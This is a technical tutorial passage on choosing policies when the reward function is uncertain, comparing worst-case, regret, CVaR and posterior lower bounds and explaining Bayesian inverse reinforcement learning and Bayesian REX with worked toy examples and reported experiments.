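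Regan and Boutilier argue that optimising for the worst case produces overly conservative policies, whereas regret penalises a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward. They tested both approaches on 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions. Their program asked a simulated user whether the reward for a given state and action was at least some number, and recomputed its policy after each answer. The regret-based policies lost much less under the true reward than the worst-case ones. When the questions targeted the states that mattered most for regret, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68 per cent of their original total width. The problems were small and the user never gave a wrong answer, but the result shows that a program can find an optimal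 policy while most of the uncertainty about the reward remains.

A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a sharpshooter that hits 72 targets in 100 steps and earns 82, 72 and 70 under the three rewards. Idle's worst-case regret rises from 28 to 90, while play's stays at 85. Play now ranks above idle, although neither policy has changed. The other scores don't have this problem, since each policy's score depends only on its own returns.

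### Measuring against the demonstrator

BROIL combines the average with CVaR and maximises

λ·E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_δ[ψ(π, R)]

Only the average counts at λ = 1, and only the tail counts at λ = 0. The quantity ψ can be the policy's expected return, V(π, R), which gives what the BROIL paper calls the robust objective. It can also be the policy's lead over the demonstrator, V(π, R) − V(demonstrator, R), which the paper calls baseline regret even though higher values are better.

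In one experiment, Brown and colleagues modelled a factory machine that becomes riskier to run as it ages. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and treated the worst 1 per cent of outcomes as the tail. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ made performance much better in the tail and only slightly worse on average.

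The other BROIL experiment shows how much the choice of ψ matters. A single demonstration crosses a small grid on white cells and avoids the red ones, but doesn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out leads through red. The policy with the best average return takes the shortcut. The robust objective with λ = 0 still leads the agent through one red cell, because white cells probably have negative rewards too and a long detour crosses many of them. Baseline regret with λ = 0 avoids red cells. The demonstrator never entered them, so under any reward function that penalizes them heavily, a policy that does enter them performs much worse than the demonstrator.

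The follow-up *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that, in general, baseline regret makes it riskier to explore states that the demonstrator didn't visit. This caution is useful if the demonstrator had a reason to avoid those states, but can be too strict if the demonstration just started somewhere else. We can't tell which applies in the grid experiment, because it has no true reward. Brown and colleagues compared the policies on the same posterior sample that BROIL had optimised against.

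### Where zero lies

Suppose the first of the three rewards also subtracts 30 points in the starting state. Every episode loses these points exactly once, so the subtraction changes neither the order of the policies under that reward nor the reward's fit to the preferences. The returns under that reward become −10 for play, 75 for long play and 70 for idle. The worst-case scores are now −10, −3 and −20, and long play moves from second to first.

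An undetectable change in the reward has therefore changed the cautious ranking. Quantiles, CVaR and mean minus standard deviation can have the same problem. Ranking by the average avoids it, because every policy's average drops by 10. Regret and BROIL's baseline regret also avoid it, because each subtracts one return from another under the same reward, so the change cancels.

Adding a constant at every step favours long episodes and can also change the cautious ranking. If we add 0.02 to all three rewards, the per-step values become 0.12, 0.02 and 0.

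| Policy | Return at 0.12 per step | Return at 0.02 per step | Return at 0 per step | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play | 22 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| long play | 123 | 33 | 15 | 15 |
| idle | 120 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case order now matches the true order of long play, play, idle. Ranking by mean minus one standard deviation now gives the same order, with scores of 9.8 for long play, 9.4 for play and −5.8 for idle. Measuring policies against a demonstrator whose episodes are much shorter would not remove this constant. The person's one label fits the shifted rewards slightly better than the original ones, so the data give no reason to prefer the first ranking to the second.

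A linear reward has no separate constant term, so a policy that accumulates no features scores exactly 0. But if some weighted sum of the features is the same in every state, the weights can still add a constant to the reward at each step.

### A common scale

Rescaling a reward does not change how that reward orders the policies, but it changes how much the reward counts relative to the others. Multiplying the third reward in the shooting game by ten gives returns of 80 for play, −30 for long play and −200 for idle. The worst-case regrets become 85, 110 and 280, which moves play from last to first. The order by average return also becomes play, long play, idle.

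Fixing the total size of the weights, as Brown and Niekum do, removes this freedom, but the result then depends on the units of the features. Suppose we count survival in hundreds of steps instead of single steps. The three pairs of weights become (1, 10), (1, 0) and (1, −2), and we divide them by 11, 1 and 3 to make their absolute values sum to 1. The averages are then about 4.8 for play, 7.8 for long play and 0.8 for idle, so play now ranks above idle. If we count single steps and normalise in the same way, idle stays ahead. Someone has to choose the units, because the demonstrations don't determine them.

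### Gaussian posteriors and long episodes

If the posterior over the weights is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the lower bound has a simple formula. Let μ be the mean of the weights and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors go together. The expected return w·Φ is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so it is normal too, with

mean = μ·Φ and variance = ΦᵀΣΦ

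In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The 5 per cent lower bound is therefore

L(π) = μ·Φ − 1.645·√(ΦᵀΣΦ)

For a Gaussian posterior, the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, and CVaR at 5 per cent is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations. These two scores and the mean minus k standard deviations therefore differ only in how heavily they penalise spread.

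Now suppose a policy behaves in much the same way throughout an episode of T steps, and let f be its average features per step. Then Φ = T·f, and T comes out of both terms:

L(π) = T·( μ·f − 1.645·√(fᵀΣf) )

The mean and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The expression in brackets is the 5th percentile of the policy's reward per step. If it is positive, a longer episode always raises the bound. A policy whose reward per step is clearly negative scores badly even without a penalty. The penalty turns a long policy's good score into a bad one only when the average reward per step is positive but the 5th percentile is negative.

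Suppose that a target in the shooting game is worth exactly 1 point and that the value of a step is normally distributed with mean 0.027 and standard deviation 0.052, as in the three original rewards. The 5th percentile of a step's value is then about −0.060. The lower bounds are 4.0 for play, −38.7 for long play and −59.7 for idle, so idle ranks last.

With more labels of the same uninformative kind, the posterior might narrow around the same wrong mean. If the standard deviation fell to 0.01, the 5th percentile would be about +0.010 per step. Play's bound would then be 11.0 and idle's 10.2, but an idle policy that survived for more than about 1,080 steps would outrank play. The lower bound guards against a useless long policy only while the posterior still allows survival to be worthless or harmful.

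An error in a weight is the same at every step, so its effect on the total reward grows in proportion to T, and longer episodes don't average it out. Independent chance events partly cancel over many steps, so the standard deviation of their total effect grows roughly with the square root of T.

### When uncertainty changes the order

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can lower every score without changing the ranking. If two policies have the same penalty, their lower bounds are in the same order as their means. The order flips only if the policy with the higher mean has a penalty that is larger by more than the difference in means.

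Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, make the same point about rules for assigning treatments to patients. The recorded outcome may overstate the true benefit by up to a known amount, so they subtract that amount before comparing rules and replace any negative result with zero. If every outcome might be overstated by 0.1, every rule loses 0.1 and the order stays the same, provided no outcome falls below zero. If only one drug's outcomes are in doubt, the rules that prescribe it most often lose the most.

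Conversely, two policies can have very uncertain returns even when their order is almost certain. Long play hits 15 more targets than idle and survives 100 fewer steps, so it is better whenever a step is worth less than 0.15 points. Under the Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 0.052, the probability that a step is worth less than this is about 99 per cent. Each policy's own return has a standard deviation of around 50 points, but most of that comes from the 900 steps that both policies survive, and it cancels in a comparison under the same reward. Regret takes this cancellation into account, whereas separate lower bounds penalize each policy for its full uncertainty.

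## What a lower bound guarantees and what it assumes

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound rests on a short argument. Suppose every bound is valid, so that L(π) ≤ V(π, R*) for each candidate. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π* the candidate that is truly best, and write V(π) for the return under the true reward. Then

1. V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because the chosen policy's bound is valid.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), because the chosen policy has the highest bound.
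3. V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*), by combining the two.

The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most the gap between the best policy's true return and that policy's lower bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the result folklore and point out that it holds regardless of the problem's structure. It applies whether the uncertainty comes from too few recorded rewards or from not knowing the reward function.

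In the shooting game, the worst-case scores of 8 for play, −3 for long play and −20 for idle are valid lower bounds on the true returns of 10, 15 and 0. The rule picks play, which is 5 points worse than long play. The guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 15 − (−3) = 18. The first two steps also work with any other candidate in place of π*, so the chosen policy earns at least the highest lower bound, here 8.

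### Why only the best policy needs good data

Choosing by point estimates gives a weaker result. If V̂ is the estimate and π̂ now has the highest estimate, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first bracket is how far the estimate undervalues the best policy, and the second is how far it overvalues the chosen one. Any candidate might be chosen, so the data must rule out a large overestimate for every candidate. If valid lower bounds replace the estimates, the second bracket cannot be positive. A candidate for which the data are uninformative gets a low bound and does no harm.

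Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, quantify the difference for learning from logged data. They give each policy a coverage coefficient, roughly how much more often the policy visits some states and actions than the data do. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall grows with the square root of the largest coefficient among all candidates when selecting by point estimates, but only with the square root of the best policy's coefficient when selecting by lower bounds. If the best policy has a coefficient of 4 and the worst-covered candidate has 400, the guarantees differ by a factor of ten. When nobody has recorded the rewards, the equivalent of good coverage is having demonstrations and preferences that narrowly constrain w·Φ for the best policy, even if they barely constrain it for the others.

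Policies that the logged data cover poorly still need valid bounds. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier method that scored a policy at minus infinity if it would take an action in some logged cases that the logging policy never took. They instead assume the worst possible reward in those cases, so a policy with a tenth of its cases uncovered is penalized only for that tenth.

### Certifying that one policy beats another

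The guarantee covers the selected policy and leaves the order of the rest open. To show that policy a beats policy b, one has to compare them under the same reward:

V(a, R) − V(b, R) = w·(Φ(a) − Φ(b))

If the 5th percentile of this difference over the posterior is above zero, the posterior probability that a beats b is at least 95 per cent. The shooting game has three equally likely rewards, so the 5th percentile is the lowest of the three differences.

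| Difference in return | 0.1 per step | 0 per step | −0.02 per step | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play − idle | −80 | 10 | 28 | −80 |
| long play − idle | 5 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| long play − play | 85 | 5 | −11 | −11 |

When each policy's lower bound is computed separately, play's is 28 points higher than idle's. But play scores 80 points lower than idle under one of the three rewards, so the data don't show that play is better. They don't show that idle is better either, because it scores 28 points lower than play under another reward. Long play scores higher than idle under all three rewards, so the data do show that long play is better than idle.

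Such certificates weaken when chained. If a beats b and b beats c, each with 95 per cent probability, the guaranteed probability that a beats c is only 90 per cent.

A rule can also select policies by their differences, as in Syed and Schapire's game against the expert. Jiang and Xie discuss choosing the policy with the largest worst-case lead over a fixed reference policy, which can be any policy, and credit the approach to Bhardwaj and colleagues. The reference's lead over itself is zero, so if it is on the list, the winner's worst-case lead is at least zero. The winner then cannot be worse than the reference, as long as the true reward function is among those considered. A hospital that already uses one lifting policy might want this assurance before replacing it. However, the policy chosen depends on the reference. In the shooting game, long play wins with a worst-case lead of 5 when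 idle is the reference. When play is the reference, long play could be 11 points worse, so the rule keeps play and passes over the best policy.

### What "95 per cent" means

The argument so far assumes that the bounds are valid. A lower bound L taken from a posterior percentile is a credible bound, which means that, given the prior, the preference model and the data, there is a 95 per cent probability that the policy earns at least L under the true reward. A 95 per cent confidence bound is defined differently. If the true reward stayed fixed and someone collected fresh labels and recomputed the bound many times, at least 95 per cent of those bounds would hold.

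How often a Bayesian lower bound holds on average over the prior can differ a lot from how often it holds for a particular true reward function. Suppose a policy's return equals one unknown weight θ, the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and θ is measured once with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement, and the 5 per cent lower bound is that mean minus 1.16. Averaged over values of θ drawn from the prior, the bound holds exactly 95 per cent of the time. If θ is 0, it holds in 99 per cent of repetitions, but if θ is −2, it holds in only 63 per cent. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, so the bound is least reliable when a policy is much worse than the prior suggests, which is when a cautious user most needs it.

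Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, scores actions by the posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Guo describes this score as a decision rule that is a valid lower confidence bound only under the corresponding statistical assumptions. If those assumptions fail, the rule may still choose well, but the nominal 95 per cent level no longer describes how often the bound holds.

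The preference model can be wrong as well as the prior. A wrong confidence parameter β makes the posterior too narrow or too wide, and so does treating related labels as independent evidence. For example, the 66 labelled pairs from 12 ranked demonstrations all follow from 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Multiplying the probabilities of all 66 pairs can make the posterior much narrower than the person's judgements justify. Counting every label four times would roughly halve the posterior's standard deviation without adding any information.

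### Rewards that the features cannot express

Even a perfect posterior over the weights covers only rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose the true reward also contains a term h(s) that no combination of features reproduces. The true return is then w·Φ(π) plus the total of h over the episode, and the bound covers only the first part. For example, suppose the shooting game also has bystanders, but the features count only targets and steps. A policy that hits 10 targets and 12 bystanders then has the same feature counts, and so the same lower bound, as a policy that hits 10 targets and no bystanders in the same number of steps. More labels won't separate the two policies, and may narrow the posterior around the weights that best approximate the missing term in the demonstrations.

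One can work out how much of the guarantee survives if the missing term is small. Suppose h is never larger than ε in either direction, the bounds are valid for w·Φ, and the chosen policy's episodes last T steps. Its true return is then at least L(π̂) − εT, so the guarantee becomes

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*) + εT

With ε = 0.05 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the extra term is 50 points. This term depends on the chosen policy's episode length, so ranking by a lower bound partly loses the advantage of needing good information only about the best policy.

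### Bounds that have to hold together

The proof needs only the chosen policy's bound to be valid. But the policy is chosen using the data, so one whose bound is too high by chance is more likely to be selected. For a guarantee in the repeated-sampling sense, the usual remedy is to make all the bounds hold at once. With ten candidates, computing each bound at 99.5 per cent confidence keeps the probability that any of them fails to at most 5 per cent. The intervals widen slowly as candidates are added. In those that Xiao and colleagues use, the half-width is proportional to √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of candidates. At δ = 0.05, going from one candidate to a thousand widens the intervals by about 82 per cent.

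As with the optimizer's curse, the selection guarantee needs no such correction only if the posterior is correct. In that case, the choice of policy is fixed given the data, and 95 per cent of the posterior probability still lies above the chosen policy's 5th percentile.

Adding up the chances of failure also assumes the worst case, in which no two bounds fail together. Bounds that come from one reward posterior tend to fail together. In the Gaussian version of the shooting game, where only the value of a step is uncertain, each bound is the number of targets minus 0.060 for each step. All three bounds fail exactly when a step is worth less than −0.060, so the chance that they all hold is 95 per cent, well above the 85 per cent guaranteed by adding up the chances of failure.

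However, a single wrong weight can invalidate every bound on the list. If a step is really worth −0.1, the policies play, long play and idle earn 0, −75 and −100, all below their bounds of 4.0, −38.7 and −59.7. Comparing the bounds with one another does not reveal the error. In this case they still rank the policies correctly, but play falls short of its guaranteed minimum return of 4.

### Objections to caution

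A cautious rule can reject a policy merely because it is unfamiliar. If the best candidate behaves unlike anything in the demonstrations, L(π*) is very low, and the guarantee allows the chosen policy to be much worse than the best one. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the lower bound rejects the best policy. The usual reply is that the chosen policy still performs nearly as well as any good candidate that the data cover. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid a disaster, but not for someone who trained new policies to surpass the demonstrator.

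Xiao and colleagues study whether caution is the best rule in a simple problem where each candidate is an "arm" with some number of recorded rewards. A rule scores arm i by its average reward plus α/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of records, and picks the arm with the highest score. The rule is cautious if α is negative, neutral if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. They prove that, for a suitable range of α, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much better worst case. The worst case depends on the least-observed arm, which a cautious rule misses when it is the best and an optimistic rule picks when it is bad.

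They also prove that, for any rule, there are problems on which it does worse than some other minimax-optimal rule by a factor that grows without limit as the data increase. The proof uses two arms and a pair of mirror-image problems, so a bias that helps in one problem hurts in the other.

A cautious rule does well if the records cover at least one good arm, whereas an optimistic rule needs them to cover every arm worse than some good one. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, five of ten arms, chosen at random, have plentiful records and the other five have one each. The cautious rule then has the smaller upper bound on regret with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent. This result compares bounds, not actual regret, but in their simulations the cautious rule was also the best of the three rules tested on a growing share of problems as the number of arms rose. With only two arms, the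 cautious and optimistic rules each did better half the time. With 100 arms, the cautious rule did better when the records came mostly from the best or tenth-best arm, and the optimistic rule did better when the records hardly covered the good arms. Demonstrations by a competent person resemble the first of these cases, unless the best candidates are much better than the demonstrator.

The other result uses a different criterion. Xiao and colleagues divide each rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when it is already known which arm is best. Under this criterion the cautious rule is nearly optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the division reduces the penalty for large regret when the best arm is poorly observed, which is when the cautious rule does badly. Xiao and colleagues claim only to have characterised when caution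 helps, which is when the data are informative about the best choice.

One can also defend caution as a preference. Xiao and colleagues cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem that a decision-maker whose choices satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, ranks options by their worst-case expected utility. A hospital that accepts those axioms has a reason to be cautious even if another rule would lose less on average.

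A more recent objection concerns the worst case. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a program that receives a prompt and several candidate responses and must return an acceptable one. The true reward function belongs to a known class and assigns 1 to acceptable responses and 0 to all others. The cautious rule keeps every function in the class that fits the training data and assigns 1 to at least one of the candidates, then scores each response by the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns it.

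In one of their constructions, the responses are numbered and each reward function accepts all responses up to some cut-off, which varies by prompt. Whatever the cut-off, the lowest-numbered candidate is acceptable if any candidate is, so its minimum reward is 1 and the rule succeeds. In another, there are two responses. Each reward function always accepts the first, except on one prompt, where it always accepts the second and may reject the first. On a prompt missing from the training data, some of the remaining functions accept only the first response and others accept only the second, so both responses have a minimum reward of 0 and the rule cannot choose between them.

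Hanneke and colleagues solve both cases by learning to compare responses in pairs and returning the one with the most wins. If the comparisons between good and bad responses are correct, every good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good response and is never returned.

Ranking by the minimum fails in the second construction, but ranking by a quantile may still work. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each equally likely to be the special one, and on each prompt the response that isn't guaranteed to be acceptable is acceptable half the time. On an unseen prompt, the first response is then acceptable with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, so the 5th percentile of its reward is 1, while the second response's is 0. Ranking by a quantile works here because it can discount an unlikely exception, but it requires believable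 probabilities over the rewards.

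## How a distribution over rewards is computed

Computing a quantile requires a probability for every plausible reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir showed how to compute these probabilities from a demonstrator's actions. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed actions given that reward.

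### Learning from a demonstrator's actions

The Q-value Q*(s, a, R) is the expected return under reward R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and chooses actions with higher Q-values more often:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b, R))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in the state. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with actions in place of episodes, and β now represents confidence in the demonstrator. Suppose route A has a Q-value of 5 and route B a Q-value of 4 under one reward, and the values are swapped under a second reward. If a driver takes route A, the odds of the first reward over the second rise by a factor of 2.7 if β = 1, and by a factor of 148 if β = 5. The probability of a whole demonstration is the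 product of the action probabilities at each step.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at zero when most states probably have negligible reward, and one that favours values near the two extremes when the task has a few goal states.

The posterior has no simple formula, so they draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which works as follows:

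1. Start from any reward.
2. Propose a reward close to the current one.
3. Divide the proposal's prior times likelihood by the current reward's prior times likelihood.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposal. If it is 0.4, for example, move with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise record the current reward again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. Users normally discard the first stretch, called the burn-in, because it depends on the starting point. After that, they often keep only every tenth or twentieth reward, because consecutive rewards are nearly identical.

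Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the likelihood contains optimal Q-values, so the program has to solve the environment again to find the best policy for every proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by keeping the current best policy and checking whether it is still best under the proposed reward. If it isn't, a few rounds of improvement are usually enough to find the new best one. They also proved that, with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps the sampler needs grows only with the square of the number of states. But this helps only where one can list the states, and an Atari screen has far too many possible states.

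### Bounding regret with sampled rewards

Brown and Niekum use such a sample to compute their upper bound on policy loss. For each sampled reward, they compute the evaluation policy's loss relative to the best policy the environment allows. They then sort these losses from smallest to largest and return one near the high end. With N samples and a quantile level α of 0.95, the loss at position 0.95N would estimate the true 95th percentile, but it would be too low about half the time.

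Their correction uses the fact that each sampled loss has a probability α of lying below the true quantile. The number of losses below it therefore follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). To be 95 per cent confident that the returned loss is at least as large as the true quantile, they take position

k = ⌈ Nα + 1.645·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉

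where the brackets mean rounding up. In the grid-world tests, the chain ran for 10,000 steps, and Brown and Niekum discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 rewards. The formula then selects the 478th loss, where the uncorrected estimate would be the 471st. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest loss doesn't give 95 per cent confidence, since the chance that all 58 lie below the true quantile is 0.95⁵⁸, or just over 5 per cent.

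The user chooses the level α according to how cautious they want to be about the reward, while the 95 per cent confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite sample. If the prior or β is wrong, the correction still makes the bound more reliable against sampling error, but the bound estimates the wrong quantile.

### How the regret bound performed

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight types of terrain, and a move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. They drew the true weights at random, took 100-step demonstrations from an optimal policy, and set β to 100. The policy they evaluated came from Abbeel and Ng's imitation algorithm. They compared against a theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire, which needs no prior. The table gives the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true loss.

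| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the 95th percentile does with one. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so two cells differ in reward by at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. The theoretical bound is no lower than that, so it gives no information here.

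However, the test favoured the Bayesian bounds, because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the sampler used as its prior, and the demonstrator was as good as the high β implied. Under these conditions, a posterior quantile should hold about as often as claimed.

Brown and Niekum relaxed the second condition by making the demonstrator act at random 20 per cent of the time. With β (which they write as c) above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were still highly accurate and tighter than the worst case. At β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss, because a random action then counts as strong evidence for some reward under which it was the right action, and the posterior narrows around such rewards. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

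They also varied the quality of the evaluation policy by replacing the best action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, all but the 99th-percentile bound held less often as the policy got worse. This is a problem for ranking because understating the loss of bad policies moves them up the list. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95 per cent of the time, even for policies that were wrong in over three quarters of the cells.

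Brown and Niekum had no model of the traffic in the driving test, so they estimated the Q-values with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Averaged over 20 repetitions, this bound ranked the three policies as intended, but they don't report how often a single repetition did. The averages for the two best policies, 0.85 and 1.09, are close enough that some repetitions could have put them in the wrong order.

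In a last experiment, they used the bound to improve a policy. They started from the best policy under the most likely reward and repeatedly changed the action in one cell, each time choosing the change that most lowered the 99th percentile of the loss. The demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The original policy crossed red cells, and the improved one avoided them.

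### Sampling only the last layer

Finding the best policy for a single reward can take hours in an Atari game. Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the likelihood with one based on preferences between demonstrations. The Bradley-Terry formula computes this likelihood from the returns that a candidate reward assigns to the two episodes, so it doesn't require the best policy for that reward. The method extends the earlier T-REX, which fits a single neural network to ranked demonstrations and so gives a point estimate.

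The data for each game are 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by game score, which gives 66 pairs. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen, so the ranking is the method's only information about the score.

Next they train a network to turn the screen into features. The input is four consecutive greyscale frames, and the output is a list of 64 numbers, φ(s). The ranking alone could serve as the training signal, but with so few demonstrations the features might fit the 66 preferences and miss other things that matter to the true reward. The network therefore also trains on four tasks that need no labels:

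- predicting which action led from one state to the next;
- predicting the next state's features from the current features and the action;
- predicting how many steps separate two states in a demonstration;
- reconstructing the frames from the 64 numbers.

For example, the first task makes the features follow the player's movement, while the third favors features that track progress through the game. In most games, training uses 60,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 steps long.

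Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and treat the reward as a linear function of its output, R(s) = w·φ(s), so the posterior covers only the 64 weights w. Sampling is fast because the return of a demonstration is w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of its features. The program computes the 12 sums once and stores them. Each proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and the 66 Bradley-Terry terms. If the whole network could change, each proposal would require running every frame through it again, which is 12,000 passes for demonstrations of 1,000 steps.

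The sampler starts from a random weight vector of length 1. It proposes a new vector by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 (0.05 for the game Seaquest) to the weights and rescaling the result to length 1. It accepts or rejects the proposal by the usual acceptance ratio, with β = 1. The chain runs for 200,000 steps. Dropping the first 5,000 and keeping every 20th step after that leaves 9,750 reward functions.

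To score a policy, Brown and colleagues run it for 100 episodes and average the feature sums to estimate Φ(π). They stack the sampled weights as the rows of a matrix W, so WΦ(π) lists the policy's expected return under every sampled reward. The policy's score is the 5th percentile of these returns. A single matrix product can compute the returns for all the candidate policies if each policy's Φ(π) is a column of a second matrix.

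Drawing 100,000 samples this way took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. They estimate that one sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than 10 hours of training on a powerful graphics card. The comparison leaves out the time for pretraining the features and assumes that each new reward requires training from scratch, whereas PolicyWalk starts from the previous policy. Even if starting from the previous policy cut the training time by 99 per cent, 100,000 samples would take more than a year.

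This speed requires extra assumptions. The features are frozen, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about them. The posterior also depends on the scale of the features. The weights have a fixed length and β is always 1, so doubling the size of the features has the same effect on the likelihood of every label as setting β to 2.

Unlike Brown and Niekum's procedure, Bayesian REX takes the quantile directly from the sorted list, with no correction. Its 9,750 samples are not independent, because the chain moves in small steps. Noise of 0.005 in each of 64 weights turns the vector by a little over 2 degrees, and 20 such steps in random directions turn it by about 10 degrees at most. If the posterior is broad, the chain explores it slowly, and the extreme returns that determine the 5th percentile depend on relatively few of its separate visits. With independent samples, a correction would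 hardly matter, since it would move the bound from the 488th lowest return to about the 452nd. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing as a condition for their bounds, along with good features and accurate preferences.

### The prior on the worst demonstration

Bayesian REX also rules out some weights in advance. Brown and colleagues explain that they give zero prior probability to any reward under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. The formula printed in the paper instead permits a reward only if exp(βw·Φ(τ₁)) is less than 0, where τ₁ is that demonstration. No exponential is negative, so taken literally the formula would forbid every reward. The condition that matches their explanation is

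w·Φ(τ₁) ≥ 0

They added it so that an agent could train well on the learned rewards, and they say it only shifts the range of returns and leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged. That would be true if one could add a constant to every episode's return. But with a linear reward and weights of fixed length, changing the worst demonstration's return generally requires changing the weights, and the new weights may fit the preferences better or worse.

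In the shooting game, the lower-ranked demonstration hit 2 targets in 30 steps. If a target is worth 1 point, the prior excludes every reward function that gives less than −1/15 of a point per step. This removes some of the reward functions under which a long, useless episode does worst, which are the ones that reduce an idle policy's lower bound. But the prior constrains only one episode, so a policy that reaches other states can still have a very negative return.

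### Actions or preferences as evidence

Both methods are computationally feasible in small environments. Brown and colleagues compared them on 100 random grid worlds of 6 by 6 cells with four features. They trained a policy on the mean reward from each posterior and measured that policy's loss under the true reward.

| Data | Method | 2 episodes | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
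| optimal demonstrations, preferred to random episodes | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| random episodes, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| random episodes, treated as demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

Thirty ranked episodes of random behaviour were as useful as 30 optimal demonstrations. With only two episodes, the ranking supplies a single comparison, and the policy is poor. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning fails on random episodes because it treats every action as evidence of what the demonstrator wants, and more episodes don't help. A variant that accepts labels of good and bad did better, but its lowest loss with 20 episodes was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

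The rankings came from the true reward and contained none of the mistakes that a person's rankings would. The experiment also tests only the mean of each posterior, and a sampler can estimate the mean accurately but still get the 5th percentile wrong.

### Ensembles and dropout

Other methods produce a collection of rewards without sampling from a posterior. An ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task. Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks as a comparison, each with different starting weights and a different selection of snippets from the demonstrations. The networks should agree where the data determine the reward, but may disagree elsewhere. The spread of a policy's returns across the networks then substitutes for the spread of the posterior.

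The five networks share no zero point. To make their returns comparable, Brown and colleagues took each network's average predicted return for the weakest of four partly trained policies and subtracted it from that network's predictions. This removes any constant that a network adds to every episode's return, but it doesn't put the networks on a common scale.

Brown and colleagues ran 100 episodes of each policy through all five networks to get a distribution of returns. With only one expected return per network, the 5th percentile would be the lowest of the five. Brown and colleagues don't say how they pooled the episodes, but such a distribution includes variation between episodes as well as disagreement about the reward. For example, the reckless driver spends 20 steps in collision in one episode out of ten and none in the others. If every network subtracts 0.9 from the return for each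 step in collision, the expected return and a lower bound on it are both −1.8, but the 5th percentile of the pooled episodes is −18. An ensemble's low quantile can therefore reflect bad luck in the game rather than doubt about the reward, which makes it hard to compare with the one from Bayesian REX.

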